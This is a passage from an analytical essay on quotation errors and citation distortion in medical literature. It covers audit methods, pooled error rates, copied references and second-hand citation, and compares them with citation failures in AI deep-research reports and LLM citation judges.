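# Quotation errors and citation distortion in medicine as a model for failures of AI research synthesis

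## What counts as misquoting a source?

A quotation error is a claim that misstates the source cited for it. "Quotation" here includes paraphrase and summary as well as word-for-word quotation. Systematic counting of these errors in medicine began with *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* (de Lacey, Record and Wade, 1985), which compared 300 references from six journals with the originals. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 such studies and estimated that about one in six quotations was wrong.

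Reports written by AI now contain the same kind of mistake. A deep-research system takes a question, plans searches, reads web pages and writes a long report with citations. Computer scientists have begun to count how often the cited pages support the report. They use different units from the medical researchers, and both groups use some words in more than one sense.

### Errors in the reference and errors in the claim

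A reference can be wrong in its bibliographic entry (the names, title, journal, year and pages that readers use to find the source) or in the claim it is cited to support. A mistake in the entry is a bibliographic error. De Lacey and colleagues called these errors major if they kept a reader from identifying the source immediately, as a wrong volume number can, and minor otherwise. Later reviewers use "major" and "minor" with different meanings for quotation errors, so anyone comparing figures across the decades needs to check which meaning applies.

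One bibliographic error lasted about fifty years. In 1887 a medical journal printed a paper on dysentery whose Czech title began "O uplavici". An abstracter mistook those words for the author's name, and in 1910 an American indexer listed the nonexistent Uplavici as having a doctorate. The paper was real, though, so a reader who found it in the journal could still check whether it supported a claim.

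A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 invented citations in papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, contrasts this with a misspelled reference, such as one to "Smtih", which a reader can still trace. Strictly speaking, a fabricated reference is not a quotation error, since there is no source to misstate, and it would barely show up in the medical audits. De Lacey and colleagues recorded references they could not obtain as unverifiable rather than wrong. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier pooling of the audits, removed untraceable references from the denominator, so a literature full of invented references could still score well by that method.

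In practice, the line between an inaccurate reference and an invented one is unclear. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, counts 17 hybrids as hallucinated, each combining a real title with wrong or invented authors, venue or year. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* classifies a reference as "inaccurate" if the real publication can still be identified, so most such hybrids would probably fall into that category instead. The choice of definition can double the reported rate. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* gives a "hallucination rate" of 55.0% for 300 chatbot references, but that includes references with any inaccuracy; 28.3% matched no existing publication.

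Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided the problem by working with totals. They searched 111 million references for titles that match nothing, then subtracted the rate of unmatched titles in the period before language models were widely used, which reflects ordinary typing and matching errors. The excess is an estimate for a whole body of papers and doesn't show whether any single reference was hallucinated.

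### Major and minor errors

De Lacey and colleagues graded each quotation as precisely correct, trivially wrong, slightly misleading or seriously misleading. In a trivially wrong quotation, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a seriously misleading one, a correspondent wrote that several studies had shown "the immediate memory span is intact" in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and cited two sources. One of them was about psychological rehabilitation after brain injury and never mentioned patients with the syndrome. This would be a quotation error even if the claim were true, because the grade depends on whether the source supports the claim. For the same reason, accurately repeating a source's false claim is not a quotation error.

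Most later researchers class quotation errors as major or minor. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all, or contradicts it. In a minor error, some detail is wrong, such as a figure that is slightly off, but the main claim stands. Baethge and Jergas illustrate these grades with the two cases from 1985, but in describing one of them they make what their own definitions would class as a minor error. They write that the Korsakoff claim rests on "sources that did not mention the condition at all", although de Lacey and colleagues had faulted only one of the two sources.

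Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, regrouped data from earlier audits and gives clearer examples of major errors. Some authors cited an article on treating cancer of the oesophagus as support for the statement that alcohol raises the risk of the disease, but the article contained nothing on causes. Others wrote that their human subjects had blood lead levels below those usually associated with kidney failure, but cited a study of lead poisoning in rats in which kidney failure persisted after blood lead had fallen to normal.

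The boundary with minor errors is less clear. One statement was that retinol (vitamin A) in the blood had no association with later cancer, where the source had found no association with breast cancer. Mogull classes this error as minor, but a reader interested in lung cancer might judge it more harshly. De Lacey and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an author who gave 8% as the death rate from liver abscesses among patients who received antibiotics and adequate drainage. The source gave that figure only for patients with a single abscess; among those with several, 71% died. Nothing in the quotation was inaccurate as it stood, but a doctor who applied it to a patient with several abscesses would have underestimated the risk of death by a factor of nearly nine.

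Auditors measure their agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Baethge and Jergas found an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it, which indicates good agreement. But Jergas and Baethge had earlier found only one study, by Reddy and co-authors, that calculated kappa separately for major and minor errors. Its kappa for minor errors was 0.26, so counts of major errors are safer to compare than counts of minor ones.

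### Secondary quotation

Suppose an author takes the incidence of a disease from a review article and cites the review, although the figure comes from a survey that the reviewers cite. This is a secondary quotation. Many researchers count it as an error even if the figure is right. Baethge and Jergas list their reasons: a reader who looks up the reference does not find the claim in its original form, the credit goes to the reviewers instead of the people who gathered the data, and secondary quotations also have a high rate of ordinary errors.

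A case from the 1985 audit shows how the last of these happens. An author cited a 1965 paper for an estimate of the percentage of all pre-school children who poisoned themselves in the mid-1960s. The 1965 paper had taken the number from an earlier study of children aged one to four in an urban population during twelve months of 1957 and 1958. The later citation gave the percentage without the original setting, ages or dates, and so presented a one-year figure from one population as an estimate for all pre-school children several years later. De Lacey and colleagues thought that errors of this sort arose because the citing author had not read the original.

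Mogull would exclude secondary quotations, which cite an intermediate paper instead of the original source, from the error rate. Mogull argues that this is improper procedure, but that auditors who flag it have not checked whether the fact itself is right. Of the 15 audits Mogull reanalysed, four counted secondary quotations as quotation errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. Separating them makes sense for counting distorted facts, but the citation is still faulty because it leads to another citation instead of to data.

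### How a deep-research system builds a report

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source deep-research systems and the parts they share. Each system divides the work among several "agents", most of which are language models with their own instructions, and each agent sees only part of the material.

The work starts with a plan. Nvidia's AI-Q has a separate planner that drafts the outline. In ModelScope's MS-Agent, the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, writes the plan before any search. A search engine then retrieves web pages, and a searcher cuts the text down to summaries or short extracts, called snippets. A researcher uses these to write notes in ordinary prose, with citations. Finally, the orchestrator assembles the notes into the report and edits it. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts one chapter at a time.

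Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. A fact may be rewritten three times between the web page and the reader, and its citation has to be carried through each rewrite. The orchestrator works largely from notes, but the finished report cites the original pages. This is the reverse of secondary quotation, in which a medical author cites an intermediate source rather than the original.

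A word-for-word quotation can still misrepresent its source. In 1985 de Lacey and colleagues found a letter that repeated an editorial's phrase about a dangerous drug that may be "contained and tamed", and presented it as a conclusion about cocaine. The editorial's writer had firmly qualified the phrase and had drawn no such conclusion. Hirsch and colleagues test snippets for the same fault, which they label "snippet missing context".

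### What an LLM judge does

Checking citations by hand is slow, so researchers leave much of it to an LLM judge, a language model that reads a claim and the text of its cited source and decides whether the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) puts each citation through three tests. An ordinary program first checks whether the link works. A judge then decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and the third test compares the facts, numbers and dates in the two. A claim passes this last test if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't contain it or leaves it uncertain.

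Such a test has no grade for minor errors, so if applied strictly it would fail "42 patients" along with the Korsakoff claim. Hirsch and colleagues use a looser scale, from no support through partial to full support. Their judge may call a claim fully supported if the source backs "most" of the information in it, so "42 patients" might well pass. They also forbid the judge to use knowledge from outside the documents, which matches the medical rule that a claim's truth does not matter when checking a quotation.

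Automated judges also make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences with the same six labels as their automated procedure. The procedure agreed with the final human verdict on 76% of the sentences (a kappa of 0.62), while the human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.71. Onweller and colleagues note that language models used as judges can favour an answer for its position or length, or because it resembles their own output. They calibrated their fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. Differences of a few percentage points between two systems deserve little weight when a judge of this quality scored them.

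### Recall, precision and the medical error rate

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which used human raters, gives the clearest definitions of the two standard measures for AI citations. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by the citations they have. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. A system that cited every relevant page for each claim, along with many irrelevant ones, would have high recall and low precision.

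Measuring citation precision requires a rule for sources that support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source supporting each half. Both count as good citations because together they support the whole sentence. A source that supports only part of a sentence does not count if the cited sources together do not support all of it, or if another source already does.

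Suppose a report makes ten claims that need citations. Six are supported by their citations: five have one citation each, and the other has two. Two more claims have citations that don't support them, one citation for the first claim and two for the second. The last two claims have no citations. In total, seven of the report's ten citations support their claims.

| Measure | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
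| Citation recall | 6 supported claims out of 10 that need a citation | 60% |
| Citation precision | 7 supporting citations out of 10 | 70% |
| Medical-style error rate | 2 unsupported claims out of 8 that carry a citation | 25% |

All three figures describe the same text, but the medical error rate indicates the fewest problems because it leaves out the two uncited claims. Baethge and Jergas point out that no study in their review counted missing citations, and this omission can have a large effect. If the writer deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and the medical error rate would fall to zero, but recall would stay at 60%. It is therefore wrong to subtract a system's recall from 100 and compare the result with a medical error rate, since the result may include claims with no citation.

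Recall also depends on which claims researchers decide need a citation, so the same report can have a different recall in different studies. Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic". The judge that Hirsch and colleagues use exempts transitions, summaries, inferences from earlier statements, and introductory sentences whose content the report covers fully later.

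A medical author reads a paper, or someone's summary of it, reduces a finding to one sentence and cites the paper. A deep-research system does something similar through a chain of summaries and notes. Both compress and retell their sources, but do they fail in the same ways?

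## How often do medical papers misquote their sources?

Baethge and Jergas pooled audits of 32,074 quotations or references and estimated that one medical quotation in six is wrong. They also estimated that for about one quotation in twelve, the source does not support the claim at all. An earlier review had put the total at one in four, but nearly all of the difference comes from how the reviewers counted, so medical authors probably haven't become more careful.

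### How an audit works

An auditor usually chooses a few journals in one specialty and draws a random sample from the reference lists of their articles. For each reference, the auditor reads the source and judges whether it supports the claim it is cited for. In the better audits, two people do this independently and settle disagreements by discussion. Judging the claims takes specialist knowledge, so most auditors stay within their own field. Of the 15 audits that Mogull reanalysed, 14 covered a single specialty. Only one team, in general surgery, chose its journals at random, while the others picked journals they thought representative.

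The quality of the audits varies. Jergas and Baethge found that 25 of 28 studies sampled references randomly, but only 15 had at least two independent raters. Poor auditing does not seem to explain the high error rates, though. Studies with both safeguards found a higher total error rate than the rest (29.9% against 21.5%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement between raters also differs from audit to audit, with kappas ranging from 0.61 to 0.96 and averaging 0.73. If two raters each mark 17% of quotations as wrong, they would agree on about 72% of quotations by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92%. Most of that agreement is on quotations that both mark as correct. When one rater marks a quotation as wrong, the other does so a little over three-quarters of the time.

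Another difficulty is that authors often cite the same reference several times for different claims. Mogull mentions one reference that a single article quoted 13 times. Yet ten of the 15 audits reported only one result per reference. In four of them the auditors recorded the most serious error they found, in one the least serious, and in one the result for the first quotation. The auditors in the other four did not explain their choice.

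De Lacey and colleagues avoided this problem in 1985 by sampling quotations from the text instead of references from the list. They found errors in 15% of their sample and judged 6.3% seriously misleading. Most later auditors sampled references.

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

Suppose an article has 100 references and cites them a total of 156 times in the text, and 25 of those quotations are wrong. An auditor would get an error rate of 25% by dividing by the number of references, or 16% by dividing by the number of quotations. The 25% figure is not a true percentage, since a single reference can account for several errors.

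Jergas and Baethge largely used the counts as the auditors had reported them, mostly per reference, and found an error rate of 25.4%. In Mogull's data, the rate is much lower per quotation than per reference. The 15 audits contained 804 errors, which is 24.1% of the 3,337 references but 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations.

In 2025 Baethge and Jergas also switched to calculating the error rate per quotation. For 22 of the 46 audits they had no count of quotations, so they estimated it by multiplying the number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in 14 studies that reported both. The pooled error rate was 16.9%. The same method gave 17.0% for the 28 audits from their earlier review, so the fall from 25.4% to 16.9% is no evidence of improvement.

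| Study | Audits | Errors counted per | Total | Major | Minor | Secondary quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Lacey and colleagues | 1 | quotation | 15% | 6.3% | – | – |
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 | mostly reference | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% | within minor errors |
| Mogull | 15 | quotation | 14.5% | 9.4% | 5.1% | 10.4%, outside the total |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 | quotation | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 5.3% |

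(Mogull gives major and minor errors as shares of all errors; the table converts them to shares of all quotations.)

The imputation has a weakness. The error rate was 12.7% in the 22 audits with an imputed denominator and 21.5% in the other 24, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Baethge and Jergas take the gap as a sign that their method is conservative.

The 12.7% may be lower than the rate in the other audits because of how auditors selected quotations. Multiplying the number of references by 1.56 to estimate the number of quotations is correct if the auditors checked every quotation of each reference. If they checked only one, the estimate includes quotations that nobody read, all counted as correct. Without the multiplication, the rate is about 20%, close to that in the other audits. Similarly, in the ten audits for which Mogull estimated the number of quotations, about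 11.5% were wrong, compared with 22.5% in the four that reported both counts. One audit with a very high rate accounts for part of that difference.

An auditor can also overstate the rate by reading three quotations of a reference, recording only the worst, and dividing by the number of references. The average for medicine therefore probably lies between 17% and the low twenties, and 17% is the more cautious figure to use.

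Two more checks suggest that 16.9% is not too high. Baethge and Jergas tested whether auditors had left some results unpublished. They found no clear sign of this, and when they added hypothetical missing studies to balance the data, the estimate rose to 18.7%. A quotation can also be wrong in more than one way, and many auditors stopped at the first error. Auditors who counted every error found an average of 1.15 per wrong quotation.

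### How many claims are unsupported?

The rates for major errors (8.0%), minor errors (7.8%) and secondary quotations (5.3%) add up to more than the 16.9% total because they come from different sets of audits. All 46 audits gave a total, but only 36 gave rates for major and minor errors, and only 18 gave a rate for secondary quotations. The rate for secondary quotations is especially uncertain. Among the audits Mogull reanalysed, it ranged from 2.0% in foot and ankle surgery to 24.9% in emergency medicine.

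Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of all quotations, which is nearly half of the 16.9% that were incorrect. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, the conference abstract for the same study, can mislead readers because it reports that 16.9% of quotations were incorrect and that "of these, 8.0%" were major inaccuracies. Read literally, this means that only 8% of the errors, or about 1.4% of all quotations, were major. The full article has a similar phrase, but its next sentence clarifies that the rate is one quotation in every twelve or thirteen. Anyone who relied on the abstract alone, which Baethge and Jergas advise against, could understate the rate of major errors nearly sixfold.

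The difference matters a good deal to someone reading a single paper. If 8% of quotations are major errors, a paper with 40 quotations will contain about three unsupported claims (40 × 0.08 = 3.2). If errors occur independently, the chance that the paper has none is 0.92^40, or about 4%. On the mistaken reading of the abstract, that chance would be above 50%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since some authors are more careful than others. Suppose half of all papers have a major error rate of 2% and the other half a rate of 14%. The average is still 8%, but now about 22% of papers with 40 quotations would have no major errors, nearly all from the careful half. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report the share of articles with at least one quotation error, which would have shown how much errors cluster, but too few audits reported it.

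### Why the next audit could find 5% or 46%

Quotation error rates vary widely between audits. The 95% confidence interval for the average rate, 14.1% to 20.0%, reflects only the uncertainty about that average. Someone about to audit a new set of journals needs the prediction interval, about 5% to 46%, which also accounts for the differences between audits.

The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong quotations to correct ones. A rate of 16.9% corresponds to log-odds of −1.59. Baethge and Jergas estimate that the true rates behind the audits vary around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Two standard deviations in each direction give log-odds of about −3.0 and −0.2, which convert back to 5% and 45%. Uncertainty in the average widens this interval slightly. For major errors alone, the interval is 2% to 26%, so a paper with 40 quotations might contain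 one unsupported claim or ten, depending on the field.

Medical specialty explains little of the variation in error rates. Surgical and non-surgical fields have similar total rates, although auditors reported fewer minor errors in surgery (5.0%) than in non-surgical fields (13.0%). Audits of the same specialty can differ as much as audits of different ones. Mogull's recalculation gives an error rate of 34.2% for one audit of orthopaedic journals and 17.9% for another from about two years later.

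The choice of journals may matter more. The two orthopaedic teams had two journals in common, the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and their results for each were close: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that some journals print more misquotations than others.

A journal's prestige is a poor guide to its error rate. Baethge and Jergas found a correlation of −0.25 between error rate and impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Journals with higher impact factors tend to have slightly fewer errors, but impact factor accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error rate (Baethge and Jergas give 7.5%). The number of references in an article is also a poor guide, as 14 studies found no link with the error rate and two found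 a link.

High rates of misquotation also appear outside the American and British journals that supplied most of the samples. Putterman, in *Quotation accuracy*, checked quotations in Israeli medical journals and found that fewer than 80% agreed completely with the source and about 7% had no support in it.

### Has accuracy improved since 1985?

The audits cover quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in error rates over that period (the slope was −0.002 in log-odds per year) and conclude that the rates have stayed constant since this research began.

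That is a little stronger than the data allow. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.03 to 0.02. If the rate started at 17%, slopes in that range would put it between about 13% and 20% after ten years, and in a far wider range after forty. A moderate improvement or decline could go undetected among audits that differ this much.

Still, there is no evidence that error rates have fallen. Jergas and Baethge had found no trend in the 28 earlier audits either. Mogull compares an early audit with the average of all 15 in his analysis. De Lacey and colleagues' error rate in 1984 was 14.4%, excluding the one journal they had chosen for its many review articles. The average of the 15 audits, which span nearly 25 years, is 14.5%.

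The most recent quotations in the 2025 review date from 2022, when few authors were writing with language models. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be one of the last to be largely unaffected by AI, which makes it a useful baseline for human writing.

### Are the raters too strict?

Some of these errors may only reflect auditors being too strict. Baethge and Jergas reply that although there is no gold standard, checking a quotation is often straightforward, most auditors worked from clear definitions, and pairs of raters usually agreed. Agreement between raters is limited evidence, however, because two raters who are both too strict can also agree.

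A better reply is that many auditors were lenient. Jergas and Baethge give the example of an author who writes that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites several references. Strictly, the author should cite a source that says the debate has been long. In an earlier audit of their own journal, Baethge and a colleague accepted references that were merely examples of the debate. Jergas and Baethge think this was the usual practice, based on the cases other auditors describe.

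Researchers are perhaps best placed to judge whether others cite their work correctly. In 2022, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield emailed 127,928 researchers for *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (2025), sending each a real paragraph in which someone else cited one of their articles, with questions about the citation. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, almost exactly the pooled rate from the medical audits. On another question, 6.5% said that their article was unrelated to the statement it was cited for, and 1.6% said that it contradicted the statement. These add up to 8.1%, compared with 8.0% for major errors in the audits.

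A match this close must be partly luck. Only about 2% of the researchers replied, which Wakeling and colleagues attribute largely to spam filters, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Authors may also be touchy about their own work. But the respondents don't seem to have been overly strict, since about a quarter said that the citation oversimplified their article, and 43.7% of those still called it appropriate.

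Pavlovic and co-authors found a lower rate. They checked 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited biomedical articles that members of their team had written and found 9.2% to be wrong, as Wakeling and colleagues report. Their procedure would tend to lower the rate, because three reviewers read each citation first and consulted the cited article's first author only when they suspected an error. The author could clear the citations they suspected but wasn't asked about the ones they had accepted.

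Wakeling and colleagues also infer that the results of earlier audits varied widely mostly because researchers differed in what they counted as an error. They base this on their own survey, in which the rates ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences between disciplines were not statistically significant. Jergas and Baethge, however, believe that the differences between audits are largely real, at least for major errors.

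The orthopaedic audits support Jergas and Baethge, since two teams got similar results for the same journals but different results overall. The survey compared broad disciplines, so it could not have detected differences between individual journals. Wakeling and colleagues may well be right about minor errors, because raters agree poorly on them.

Even their own article slightly misquotes Mogull. They write that some researchers base their rates on the number of articles with at least one error, which produces a higher figure, but Mogull criticised researchers who divide the number of errors by the number of references.

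### How much do the errors matter?

Some citations support a paper's main argument, while others are only a courtesy to earlier work, and an error in the second kind does little harm. Jergas and Baethge point out that quotation errors alone do not invalidate a paper. They even consider the possibility that careful citation contributes little to scientific progress compared with ingenuity or persistence.

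There is little evidence on how much wrong quotations matter to the papers that contain them. Baethge and Jergas cite one study, which Baethge published in 2020, of how other papers quoted psychiatric articles. Baethge graded each quotation by its importance to the quoting paper's message. Of the wrong quotations, 21% were of high importance, 74% intermediate and 5% negligible. If the same proportions held elsewhere, a paper with 40 quotations would have about seven wrong ones, including one or two that were highly important to its message.

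This is a single study in one specialty, and its error rate of about 40% was the highest among the audits of general samples that Wakeling and colleagues list. The survey gives a small reason to expect less harm on average, because errors may be somewhat more common in citations that less depends on. Nearly half of the citations it covered served as general background, and respondents were less likely to call these appropriate (68.9%) than citations for a method or other technical basis (75.9%). But a misleading sentence in an introduction can still do damage if other authors copy it.

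### Other fields and single papers

Medicine is no worse than other fields. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation errors in general science journals*, checked 250 random citations and found that 25% were wrong. According to Times Higher Education, they drew the sample evenly from *Science*, *Science Advances*, *Nature*, *Nature Communications* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so the result is further evidence that a journal's prestige offers little protection against misquotation. The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate* reports that Cumberledge, Smith and a third author later found a rate of 24.27% in five leading history journals. Jergas and Baethge describe an audit of 306 references in ecology, in which 7.2% did not support the claim, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary quotations.

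Smith and Cumberledge's 25% rate for general science is more fairly compared with the 21.5% from medical audits without imputation than with medicine's 16.9%, because they sampled citations directly and did not need to impute a denominator. With 250 citations, the margin of error on the 25% is about five percentage points in either direction, so the two rates may not differ.

A few researchers have instead followed a single paper to see how later authors quote it. Baethge and Jergas excluded such studies because people tend to do them when they already suspect misquotation, although two of the audits they included have titles that name a single clinical trial. The results vary widely. Of 150 references to one hand surgery article, 53 contained major errors and another 23 contained minor ones, while 14 of 121 references to an article on primary care were wrong.

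The most extreme case Wakeling and colleagues found involves a commentary that argued against using the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies in systematic reviews. Stang, Jonas and Poole reported in 2018 that 98% of the indirect quotations they examined presented the commentary as support for using the scale, and concluded that the vast majority of people citing the commentary had not read it.

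## Why do authors misquote, and which studies do they leave out?

An auditor can see that a quotation is wrong, but usually not how the error happened. The author may have read only the abstract or not read the source at all, copied the reference from another paper's list, misread the source, or attached the wrong reference while revising. Some authors distort a source to fit their argument, which is the only one of these causes that requires them to favour a particular conclusion. This distinction matters for AI systems because they have no reputation to defend, but they do summarise sources and work from summaries, so they could still misquote for some of the other reasons.

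### Copied references

Repeated misprints are the best-known evidence that authors copy references. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* (2002) examined citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 had a wrong volume, page or year. These 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

If authors made these slips independently, few would match. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint at 1 in 10,000, for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is far too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of four wrong. Their fuller account, *Theory of citing* (2011), allows for a chance as high as 1 in 50. Even then, a given misprint should appear about four times among 196 misprints, not 78 times, so most of the repeats must be copies.

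At least 151 of the 196 authors (196 − 45) copied the reference, because they repeated an existing misprint. If the other 45 all took the reference from the paper itself, then 45/196, or 23%, did not copy.

Some of those 45 may also have been copying, and mistyped as they did so. This turns out to make little difference. Each new misprint led to an average of 3.4 copies (151/45). Copiers don't know which references are wrong, so they should copy correct ones just as often. Each reference taken from the original therefore led to about 3.4 copies, and originals make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or 23%, of the total. A more exact formula allows for new misprints made while copying:

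R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

R is the share of authors who did not copy, D is the number of different misprints, T is the total number of misprints, and N is the number of citations. For the 1973 paper, the formula gives an R of 22%.

Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the calculation for eleven other physics papers and got values of R from 11% to 58%. Assuming the true share was the same for all twelve, they estimated that it was 18% and almost certainly below 34%. This is the basis of their claim that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

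Most of these authors may still have read the paper. Someone may read a paper in a library and months later copy its details from whatever reference list is at hand. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference was no easier than typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. Both points are plausible, but they offer no data and concede that they cannot prove that copiers did not read the paper. Their definition of a "reader" also includes anyone who took the reference from a reliable database, even without opening the paper. The misprints measure where authors got the reference, and the share who read the paper could be higher or lower than the share who did not copy the reference.

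Other objections are less serious. Some authors repeated their own misprints from one paper to the next, and allowing for this raises the 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the printed articles and found that 16 were errors in the citation database. A more important limit is that only famous papers have enough misprints to study. Authors are more likely to come across an obscure paper directly, and Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that about a third of authors consulted the original for an average citation in one physics journal.

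Copying a reference leads to misquotation when authors also copy an inaccurate claim about the source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case that Hoerman and Nowicke found in the sociology of science. Cole and Cole introduced three distortions into a passage they quoted from the philosopher Ortega. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions.

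Copied claims seem to explain only a minority of quotation errors in medicine. Pavlovic and co-authors linked about a fifth of the inaccurate citations in their audit to existing chains of inaccurate citations. The real share may be higher, since copying doesn't always leave a trace.

### Second-hand reading

In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) tested whether authors report a paper less faithfully when they have read about it in someone else's work. They used a language model to score how closely a citing sentence matched the cited paper, from 1 (a completely different claim) to 5 (the same claim). Authors rarely indicate which sentence they are citing, so the score is for the best match among the cited paper's sentences that report results or conclusions.

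Chen and colleagues then assembled about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cited the same claim from the same original paper. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary, meaning another paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored on average 0.06 lower for fidelity. Their fidelity was also lower when the intermediary described the original less faithfully, as one would expect if authors had picked up the intermediary's wording.

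A difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is very small. Citing an intermediary doesn't prove that the author relied on it, and many authors who cite only the original will also have learned of it second-hand, which would make any effect look smaller. Chen and colleagues also caution that a low score is not the same as a miscitation.

Their wider analysis of 13 million sentence pairs fits the idea that authors quote less accurately when they are further removed from the source. Scores were lower when the cited paper was older, came from another field or was not freely available, and higher when authors cited their own work. Scores were also lower when the first author was more senior, perhaps because senior researchers rely more on memory.

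### Invisible triangular citations

An author who learns of a paper through an intermediary may cite only that paper and not the intermediary. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (Liu, Xu and Huang, 2026) calls this an invisible triangular citation. It is harder to detect than a secondary quotation, where the author cites the intermediary. Deep-research systems do something similar when they write from notes but cite the original pages.

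Liu, Xu and Huang looked for the practice in research on antibody-drug conjugates, cancer drugs that use an antibody to carry a poison to tumour cells. They collected 37,542 sentences citing 2,948 source papers. They then paired sentences from different papers that cited the same source, leaving out pairs in which one paper cited the other. They flagged a pair if a language model rated the sentences as similar (at least 0.60, where 1 is identical in meaning) and the two papers had at least ten references in common. Of 2,085,004 pairs, they flagged 6,165, or 0.296%.

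In one flagged pair, both authors wrote that researchers had proposed alternative ways to identify a type of breast cancer, and named the same two methods in the same order. The later author changed "assays" to "methods" and "including" to "such as". Another pair scored higher for similarity but is less convincing, because both sentences begin "In recent years" and mention progress in treating breast cancer, which two authors could easily write independently.

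Three experts reviewed 100 of the flagged pairs, and in 85 of them all three agreed that one sentence might derive from the other. This support is weaker because the experts saw only flagged pairs, so nobody knows how often they would have said the same of two ordinary sentences on the same subject.

Many of the flagged pairs may also have matched by chance. About 16.9% of all pairs had similar wording, and 27,607 pairs had at least ten references in common. If the two properties were unrelated, about 4,650 pairs would have both (27,607 × 0.169), which is three-quarters of the number flagged. Some of the remaining quarter must come from authors who work on the same narrow topic and so share both references and vocabulary. Liu, Xu and Huang describe the flagged pairs as suspected cases.

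The 0.296% figure is a share of pairs of papers, not of citations, so second-hand citation could still be common. Suppose 100 papers each cite a source once, and every author after the first copies the citation from one earlier paper. Copying would then link only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 2%, even though 99 of the 100 citations were copied.

### Abstracts, misreading and revision

The main evidence for several other causes is the experience of editors. Baethge and Jergas, who have written, reviewed and edited medical papers, say that minor errors and secondary quotations happen easily under time pressure. They think that even major errors can occur without ill intent, when an author misinterprets a source or fails to update the references after revising the text. For example, an author might change a sentence about treatment into one about causes and leave the old reference. An auditor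 would record a major error and couldn't know that the reference had once been right.

Psychologists have studied misreading and misremembering in general, though seldom in people writing papers. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) describes how people fit what they read into what they already know, and lose details that don't fit. An author could lose a qualification such as "only in patients with a single abscess" in this way.

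An author who accurately quotes a conclusion from an abstract can still pass on a claim that the study's data don't support. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) compared what authors concluded about chlorinated pools and childhood asthma with what their data showed. In 40% of the studies that found no significant link with asthma, the authors still concluded that there was one.

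### Citing to persuade

Authors writing on contested subjects have reasons to want a source on their side. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* is a laboratory's audit of how others had cited its work. Citations of the laboratory's 2020 paper on folic acid in food and birth defects of the brain and spine were inaccurate 70% of the time, compared with 12.3% for 19 of its other papers. The auditors found 21 papers that attributed an incorrect or opposite finding to the folic acid paper.

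The 70% rate is not comparable with the rates in ordinary audits, because it includes selective citation and the auditors were judging citations of their own work. But they also judged citations of their other papers, so strictness alone can't explain the gap. Persuasion might explain it, and so might citing without reading. The title of the folic acid paper gives its subject but not its result, so an author who saw only the title could have guessed the result wrong.

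### Studies that authors leave out

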